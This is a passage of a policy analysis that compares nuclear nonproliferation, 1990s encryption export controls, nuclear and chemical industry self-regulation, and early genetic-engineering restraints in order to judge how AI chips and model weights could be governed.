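Inspectors have lost track of the material in Iran that worries them most, uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the level for a bomb. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They bombed nuclear sites there again in the war that began in February 2026. Inspectors should check such material every month, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site relaying an Associated Press report. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station since June 2025.

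In November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Its head, Rafael Grossi, had said in October that there was no sign that Iran was repairing the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran refused to discuss further inspections while the United States was threatening more strikes. A body of senior clerics urged Iran's leaders to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in Iranian society and among those in power.

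Iran's critics see it as a violator that inspections helped to expose. But other governments may notice that Iran let inspectors into its declared sites and was bombed anyway, whereas North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked. If they conclude that building a bomb is safer than accepting inspections, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons will depend more on controlling the equipment needed to make them.

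### Encryption: software without a chokepoint

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks need it to move money, and criminals can use it to hide their messages. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it requires no special material, and a competent programmer can write an encryption program from methods mathematicians have already published.

For most of the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home, but a company needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, because the government wanted its intelligence agencies to go on reading foreign communications.

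In practice the rules limited key length. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export ordinary software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, sold a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a message encrypted by the 40-bit version. It took him eight days, and the same method could not have broken the 128-bit version.

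People who wanted strong encryption could already get it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters later published the code in books, took them to Europe and scanned the pages back into working software.

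Foreign companies were making strong encryption too. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman and his colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Some foreign sellers advertised that American products involved red tape and might be weak because of the export rules.

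Estimates of American companies' losses vary widely. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted losses to the American economy of between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Such forecasts depend on guesses about what foreign customers would have bought, and the higher figures suited the companies lobbying for change.

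Some of the lost business is easier to see. Brokat, a small German company, sold European banks software that added strong encryption to American browsers. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to sell strong encryption products developed outside the United States.

By then the controls had few defenders outside law enforcement and intelligence. A majority of the House had sponsored a bill to relax them. A federal appeals panel had ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech, although the court later agreed to rehear the case. In 1998 the United States had persuaded other members of an export-control group to restrict some strong encryption. But the agreement exempted free public software, and Israel, which made encryption products, was not a member. In January 2000 the government let companies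 export ordinary encryption products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review.

The National Research Council's committee thought the controls had delayed the widespread use of strong encryption, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Intelligence agencies could therefore read more ordinary messages for some years, but the controls offered little protection against a terrorist willing to take a few hours to download a better program.

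Encryption is the strongest historical support for the careful-actor argument, since much of the forbidden work moved abroad and the rules reached few determined criminals. But it supports only part of the argument, because a German company selling encryption to banks was no more dangerous than an American one. The shift took business from American companies but did not necessarily make the world less safe. The clearest harm to safety came from the weak products. In 2015, researchers found that more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates still accepted export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

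### What made the difference

Governments had more ways to control nuclear weapons than encryption. Bomb material is scarce, the plants that make it are large enough for inspectors or satellites to find, and few suppliers make the specialised equipment. Encryption software requires no scarce material, large plants or specialised equipment. AI depends on both chips, which are more like nuclear equipment, and model weights, which, once published, are more like encryption software.

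| | Nuclear material | Encryption software | Advanced AI chips | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a newcomer needs | Large plants and years of work | A computer and published methods | A supplier, or an extremely advanced factory | An internet connection, and chips to run the model |
| What outsiders can see | Many plants, though some stay hidden | Very little | Large data centres, but not single chips | Very little |
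| Who supplies it | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled dual-use item | Hundreds of companies by 1999 | One to three companies at many steps | Anyone with a copy |
| Whether a state can recover it | Sometimes, as when South Africa disarmed | No | Sometimes, by seizing it | No |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. The largest AI training runs would also be very hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest run of 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

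Belfield suggests that governments give every advanced chip an identity number, keep a register of owners and carry out random audits. An auditor could also send a coded challenge to a chip at random. If the chip did not answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

Unlike with highly enriched uranium, though, inspectors cannot tell what a chip is for by examining it, since the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Chips are also small enough to smuggle, and customers can use them remotely. However, chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so smugglers have to keep bringing in replacements, whereas bomb uranium lasts almost indefinitely.

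The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China during 2024. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled goods reliably. The controls still seem to have hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money.

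The American government has also loosened the controls itself, and a chokepoint is of little use if the government that controls it prefers to sell. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, rather than expecting to refuse them.

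Long-term chip controls may also encourage customers to find other suppliers, as encryption controls did. China is trying to build a complete chip industry. That is much harder than writing an encryption program, so the controls may hold for years, but they give Chinese companies a guaranteed reason to buy from domestic manufacturers. Belfield warns that the case for controlling chips would also weaken if developers learned to spread the training of a leading model over many small sites.

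Once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls can do little about the copies. The American government recognised this in January 2025, when it proposed to restrict exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted any that developers had already published. It abandoned the plan four months later. Weights can also leak when a company shares them only with selected researchers, as Meta's LLaMA weights did within days in 2023.

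The value of controlling unpublished models therefore depends partly on how soon a published one catches up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap changes with each important release, so that figure is a poor guide to late 2026. An average across many tests also may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. But if the gap were still the same, keeping a dangerous capability inside careful companies would give everyone else only about three months to prepare.

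Chips still matter after a model is published, because running it requires them. A criminal can run one copy on a few rented chips, and a rule on chips is unlikely to stop him. But running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, whose owner can turn a customer away or report him.

Chip controls give governments the most influence over open models before release. Training a leading open model takes thousands of advanced chips for months, usually run by a known company at a known site. A government that controls those chips can demand safety tests at that stage, even from a reluctant company. If it waits until the weights are online, it will have about as much trouble stopping their spread as officials had with the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy.

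## Can an industry police itself? Nuclear power and chemicals

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling the materials needed to build them. Civilian companies are easier to supervise than bomb-makers because they have addresses, licences and customers. A government might leave much of that supervision to the industry.

Two American industries tried to police themselves after disasters. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 American chemical makers launched the Responsible Care programme. INPO is the best-known success of industry self-regulation. Economists have studied Responsible Care more closely,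 and many of their findings are discouraging.

### How INPO works

The utilities expected to share the blame for one another's accidents. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee", according to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). Because electricity can also come from coal, gas or dams, a frightened public could demand the closure of every reactor without giving up electricity.

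Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can order a reactor to shut down. But every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO reports in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) that it had 22 members in January 2025 and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. About 375 people work there, including engineers on loan from the utilities for 18 to 24 months.

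INPO reviews each plant about every two years. Its teams include staff from other companies' plants, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 such people for short assignments in 2025. The teams compare a plant with the industry's best practice, while NRC inspectors check whether it complies with federal rules. Between visits, INPO monitors each plant's operating data for signs of decline and gives weaker plants more attention.

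INPO also grades each plant from one (best) to five (worst). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees quotes a chief executive who described the annual meeting where members learned one another's grades as "management by embarrassment". According to the executive, INPO's president, Zack Pate, showed the grades on a screen with each utility's name. Companies with a one received praise and a plaque, while those with a four or five sat through a frank discussion of their problems.

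The written reports are confidential. At first INPO sent them to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that the writers were softening their criticism because chief executives were nervous about how the reports might affect them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says this made discussions more candid. The confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

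If a company ignores INPO's recommendations, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership. If INPO discovers a violation of federal rules and the company does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it.

### Insurance and shared liability

A bad grade can also cost a utility money. INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own and which insures their plants against damage. INPO says its evaluations affect the premiums members pay. Since members bear one another's losses, they have a reason to want accurate grades.

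A separate group of insurers covers harm to the public. Its inspectors rate each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with an INPO safety index. This suggests that all three measure something real, although inspectors who see the same records might also make the same mistakes.

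Federal law makes the operators share the cost of a very large accident. If claims exceed the first layer of insurance, about $500 million, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each large reactor it runs, in instalments of about $25 million a year. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion because of a mistake at another company's plant.

No accident has triggered these payments, and by themselves they are a fairly weak incentive. If operators expect one such accident a century, the expected cost is $1.6 million a year per reactor, while a large reactor sells about $400 million of electricity a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. Operators would lose much more if the public turned against nuclear power and their own plants had to close.

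### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates in a year as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. Taylor and Wolak report that the average rose from less than 50 per cent in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. They also cite David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), who found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island, and fell most at plants where it had been highest.

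Peer pressure would produce that pattern, but so would a regulator that concentrated on the worst plants. The NRC tightened its oversight after the accident too, and a research institute funded by the utilities developed common safety guidelines. The number of companies operating reactors also fell, from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and the larger ones spread their methods to the plants they took over. Some states began to reward owners for high output. In California, a 1988 agreement fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable.

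Researchers can't easily separate these causes, because every American operator joined INPO, which left no similar plants in the country to compare against. Capacity factors also began improving before INPO existed. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

Reliability is also only an indirect measure of safety. Meltdowns are a more direct one, and no American commercial reactor has had one since 1979, over more than 4,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. At that rate, there should have been about ten such accidents since, so either reactors became much safer or the insurers were too pessimistic. But if the true risk had been one in 2,000 all along, there would still have been about a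 14 per cent chance of no accident. The absence of meltdowns is therefore good evidence that the risk was not very high, but it doesn't show much about how far INPO reduced a moderate risk.

INPO had the advantage that safety often saved utilities money. An INPO executive told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Taylor and Wolak warn that safety and profit can also conflict. Where utilities sell electricity at market prices, the price can briefly reach $3,000 per megawatt-hour, as it did in Texas in 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3 million an hour, and its owner may be reluctant to shut it down because of a valve that might be faulty.

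### Peach Bottom: who made the company obey?

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is often cited as proof that INPO can overcome a company's resistance. In Rees's account, as Taylor and Wolak summarise it, INPO found that the managers at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, were unwilling to enforce proper standards. A year later it found serious problems again. INPO's president sent the company's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but INPO still found many problems at its next evaluation. It then formed a panel of industry experts, who harshly criticised the senior managers. The company's board pushed those managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

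Taylor and Wolak's summary omits the role of the regulator, the NRC. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The company's top managers left in early 1988, while both reactors were still idle and the company had to replace their electricity. INPO had pressed the company for years but succeeded only after the NRC closed the plant.

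INPO still contributed something the NRC might have struggled to provide, because a board of directors may find it easier to replace its executives when people who run other nuclear plants say those executives are the problem. But the case does not show that INPO could have forced the change alone. In a separate discussion of INPO's powers, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one case, the NRC made its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. The paper quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In this description, the NRC plays the same role as the severe penalties at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

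### Davis-Besse: when both failed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its coolant.

The acid had been leaking for years. INPO's teams visited the plant while it leaked, and the NRC had inspectors based there, but neither organisation found the damage. In the autumn of 2001, after cracks appeared at similar reactors, the NRC's staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a desire to spare the company expense had strongly influenced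 the decision. FirstEnergy also admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

A regulator that can close a plant is therefore not enough if it hesitates to use that power or relies on what the company tells it. INPO's peer reviewers did not make up for the regulator's weakness either. In 2004 INPO issued principles for a strong safety culture, meaning the habits that lead an organisation's people to put safety first. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, so it does not appear in a simple count of accidents, and Taylor and Wolak do not mention it when they praise the industry's record.

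### The start-ups of 2026

INPO's founders all ran similar plants and feared the same public reaction. New companies, many of them from Silicon Valley, now want to build smaller reactors of new types. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) examined nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors and found that only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

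Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. It said INPO's model, which was developed around large plants, would need careful adaptation, but that Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part but did not commit. Two companies replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

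Scott Morris, a former NRC official, suggested the less flattering reason that start-ups are trying to make money and will question anything that does not directly help them do so. Newcomers have not seen INPO improve a plant's reliability and may regard it as more red tape.

The low number isn't yet evidence that the companies reject self-regulation, because many were years away from selling electricity and INPO offers full membership to operators. Eleven reactor vendors had joined its separate supplier programme, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Insurers also consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor, which may persuade some start-ups to join later.

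But the newcomers may have less reason to protect the industry. If an accident turned the public against nuclear power, a start-up with one prototype would lose much less than a utility with ten working reactors, and the start-up may make a fortune by being first. The shared liability scheme doesn't make up for this difference, because it collects the large payments only for reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts, and many of the new designs are smaller.

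Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections at existing plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify many of the planned changes and called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But at Peach Bottom, INPO needed the NRC's power. If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay outside INPO, the plants with the least operating experience may get the least scrutiny from their peers.

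### Responsible Care: a promise without a penalty

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry also fell, from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to King and Lenox. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to the safe transport of chemicals. But the codes set no targets for results. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually, but it could decide by how much and could in principle comply by using less office paper.

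Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association told members to move at the pace that was right for them. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes, partly because of antitrust law.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Around 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox took each plant's compulsory reports of toxic releases, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and added up the results:

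E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released, and w is the chemical's toxicity weight. The weights come from the government's rules on accidental spills. Companies must report spills of the most toxic chemicals at one pound, but spills of milder ones, such as isopropyl alcohol, only at 5,000 pounds. Each chemical's weight is 1 divided by its reporting threshold, so one pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

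Large plants release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each plant, King and Lenox therefore estimated what a typical plant of the same size would release in the same branch of the industry and the same year, then measured how far the plant was above or below that figure. If the typical figure is 50 weighted pounds, a plant that releases 70 is dirty for its type, even if a much larger plant releases 500.

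King and Lenox found that companies whose plants were dirtier than others of their type were more likely to be members. Large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were also more likely to be members. Measured the same way, members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

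Total weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than before, but members of the programme improved no faster than they had before it began. A trade association could easily have presented the overall fall as a success, but the comparison with non-members shows that this would have been misleading.

King and Lenox suggest that some members used the programme's reputation to hide how little they were doing. But members may have appeared to pollute more because they reported their releases more honestly. The statistical models also explained very little of the variation in how fast companies improved.

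### Correcting for who joined

King and Lenox's comparison has the same selection problem as studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Responsible Care will look less effective than it is if companies that find pollution hard to reduce join for help or protection, and more effective than it is if it attracts companies that were planning to clean up anyway.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem by looking for factors that affected whether a company joined but had no direct effect on a particular plant's pollution. Their example is Dow Chemical, which has plants in several states. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, which would then also cover its plant in Louisiana. Since New Jersey's politics do not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, a change there is more likely to come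 from the programme. Another factor they used was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

They also doubted some of the data behind King and Lenox's results. Plants had to report their output relative to the previous year, but did so in different ways. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might write 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining cancelled between three and four years of reductions.

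The method assumes that a company's plants do not influence one another's pollution. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the comparison would be less reliable. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but two research teams used different methods and neither found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

### Fewer accidents

The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and corrected for which companies joined in a similar way. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. The accidents were serious ones, which killed at least one worker or put three in hospital, according to the slides of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does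 industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Even this smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both methods suggest there was one.

Self-interest may explain the difference between accidents and pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours who may never trace it to the plant. If so, companies used the programme's advice where it also protected them and neglected it where the benefits went to other people.

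The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the companies set up the programme. This benefited the companies but gave each less reason to worry about its neighbour's safety. INPO's members have never had such protection from the effects of one another's accidents.

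### Certification by outsiders

The chemical industry did respond to criticism. Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the programme was taking research by Lenox and other critics seriously. He said it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme, which outsiders would verify. From 2005, members also had to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reported that the auditors would visit headquarters and plants, and that the association would publish each company's performance data on its website.

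These changes addressed the most obvious weakness of the original programme, but later studies found no clear improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

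Finding no clear effect does not prove that there was none. The accident result is also compatible with the earlier favourable one, since companies may have made the easiest safety improvements under the programme before certification began. But certification could plausibly disappoint because an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company sets goals, keeps records and reviews its progress, all of which a plant can do without releasing any less benzene.

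The association's own figures are not enough to show whether the programme reduces pollution. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* showed that hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 per cent since 2017, although 14 per cent more plants were reporting them. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reported a 6 per cent reduction in its measure of these pollutants over the same period. Neither set of figures compares members with similar companies outside the programme, a comparison that changed the assessment of the programme in the 1990s.

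### Conditions for effective self-regulation

The table compares INPO with Responsible Care as it was before the reforms of 2002.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every licensed operator, 22 in 2025 | About 160 of some 1,500 companies in 1996 |
| Shared fate | One accident could close the whole industry | One accident hurt every company's name, but the public still needed chemicals |
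| Who checked | INPO staff and peers from other plants | Each company checked itself |
| Cost of poor performance | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible suspension | Gentle pressure, and no expulsions |
| State power | The NRC could close a plant | Officials enforced pollution laws, but not the codes |

A small membership helps because companies can watch each other and each one matters to the group's success. But INPO didn't need an industry as small as today's, since 45 companies were operating reactors in 1995. It may have mattered more that nobody could run a reactor outside the group. In the careful-actor argument's terms, INPO had wide reach and little displacement, because no unlicensed operator could take over a member's work. Most chemical companies never joined Responsible Care, and its results on pollution were poor even among those that did.

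An industry group's power to expel members matters only if they need to belong. A chemical company could leave its trade association and go on selling chemicals, but a utility suspended by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have to explain the suspension to its insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company and can punish it. INPO meets this condition only in part. Its founders considered a board from outside the industry, but decided that utilities would not respect one and chose utility executives instead. INPO's reviewers do know in detail how a plant should run, and they are backed by a regulator. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that independent auditors achieve little if they only check paperwork and a poor result has no consequences for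 the company.

Two cases can't show which of these conditions is essential, because INPO had nearly all of them and early Responsible Care had few. Peach Bottom is the best evidence that state power matters, since INPO had its other advantages there and still failed until the NRC acted.

INPO's former head, Ellis, doubts that other industries can easily copy it. His *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) points out that utilities mostly served different regions and so competed little. They also used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so they could let each other's engineers into their plants. Oil companies, refineries and the medical industry have all looked into copying INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, where companies compete much more directly.

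Trout would recreate one part of the nuclear arrangement for AI. His proposal depends on a law requiring the leading developers to insure themselves against certain catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they owned together. Each company would then lose money if another had an accident, and the insurer could charge more for careless work. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea. Developers would have to show a jointly owned insurer how they build and test their models, and AI companies have far more secrets to keep from one another than nuclear utilities did.

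## Genetic engineering: scientists' moratoria, edited babies and DNA orders

Molecular biologists restrained themselves before any accident, whereas the nuclear and chemical industries set up their own programmes after disasters. Scientists have cited the biologists' example ever since, including in debates about editing human embryos.

### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not rule out harm, so he put off the experiment.

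Within two years Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to do this. In July 1974 Berg, Boyer, Cohen and eight other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

No one is known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted only about seven months, and few laboratories could yet do the experiments. The scientists asking for restraint had also invented the technique and were giving up work of their own, whereas Leo Szilard had little standing when he asked physicists to keep fission secret in 1939.

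In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to let most experiments resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep a few off limits. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

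### Federal money and private firms

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the guidelines also called for a committee at each research institution to oversee the work. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, but a company that took no federal money faced no such penalty. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded that spring to make medicines with recombinant DNA, could legally have ignored the guidelines.

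In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on genetic engineering, some of which would have bound companies too. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. That year Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance, which applied to everyone. The binding local rule did not stop biotechnology companies from moving to Cambridge in the following years.

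Elsewhere, most companies said they followed the guidelines, and some asked the NIH to review their plans although no law required it. They had good reasons to cooperate. They worked with university scientists who were bound by the rules, they would eventually need government approval for their drugs, and a scandal might have revived the bills in Congress.

Federally funded scientists did not always obey the NIH rules. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified material. The public learned of the breach months later from the journal *Science*, and the main consequence was an uncomfortable Senate hearing.

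In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist in Los Angeles, wanted to treat an inherited blood disease by putting new genes into patients' bone-marrow cells. While his university's committee was still considering the proposal, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. The NIH later withdrew some of his funding, and he gave up his post as head of his division. Going abroad did not protect Cline because he still wanted American grants, whereas a doctor with a rich private backer would have had less to fear.

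Scientists who followed the rules also lost time and money. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard group flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because it had a laboratory secure enough for work on the human insulin gene. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their materials. Genentech produced human insulin first, using a gene its partners had built from chemicals. The guidelines were more lenient about genes made this way. The work moved from a university to a company, but the company's method was probably safer.

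### Whether Asilomar succeeded

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg wrote that researchers had since done countless recombinant DNA experiments and that, as far as anyone knew, none had endangered public health. The guidelines were also easy to change. The NIH relaxed them several times starting in 1978, as tests suggested the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special permission.

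But if the experiments were never very dangerous, the absence of accidents is weak evidence that the rules were useful. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the fears had been groundless. His criticism relies on hindsight, since nobody had done the tests in 1974, and seven months was a short delay for finding out whether bacteria could spread cancer.

A different criticism, made by Senator Edward Kennedy, was that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda and discussed only laboratory safety. Historians such as Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), have argued that this narrow framing helped scientists keep control, because containment seemed to be a technical question that only they could answer.

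The organisers replied that they had only a few days and that safety was the urgent problem. That is a fair defence of the meeting's agenda, and outsiders could hardly have designed a weakened bacterium. But scientists also fought bills that would have given outsiders more say later. Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work as well, because by 2008 many biologists worked for companies, whereas most at the meeting had worked for public institutions.

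### What He Jiankui did

The question that Asilomar left out became practical after 2012, when scientists learned to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. An edit to a patient's blood or liver cells is not inherited, but an edit to an early embryo can end up in every cell of the future child, including its eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. Scientists call this heritable or germline editing.

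In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. A 2017 report from the American National Academies, which advise the government on science, was more permissive. It said trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight. Many European countries had already forbidden heritable editing under a 1997 treaty. China's health ministry had forbidden it in 2003, but the rules carried only light penalties.

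He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He injected their embryos with CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018 and a third child in 2019. His team also washed the virus from the sperm, which clinics already do to prevent fathers from passing HIV to their children, so the children did not need the edits for that protection. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and at least one twin seemed to have kept a working copy of the gene.

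A Chinese court later found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents and misled the doctors who implanted the embryos. The norms failed because they depended on somebody checking the documents, and a stricter norm would not have helped unless the hospital had verified the approval.

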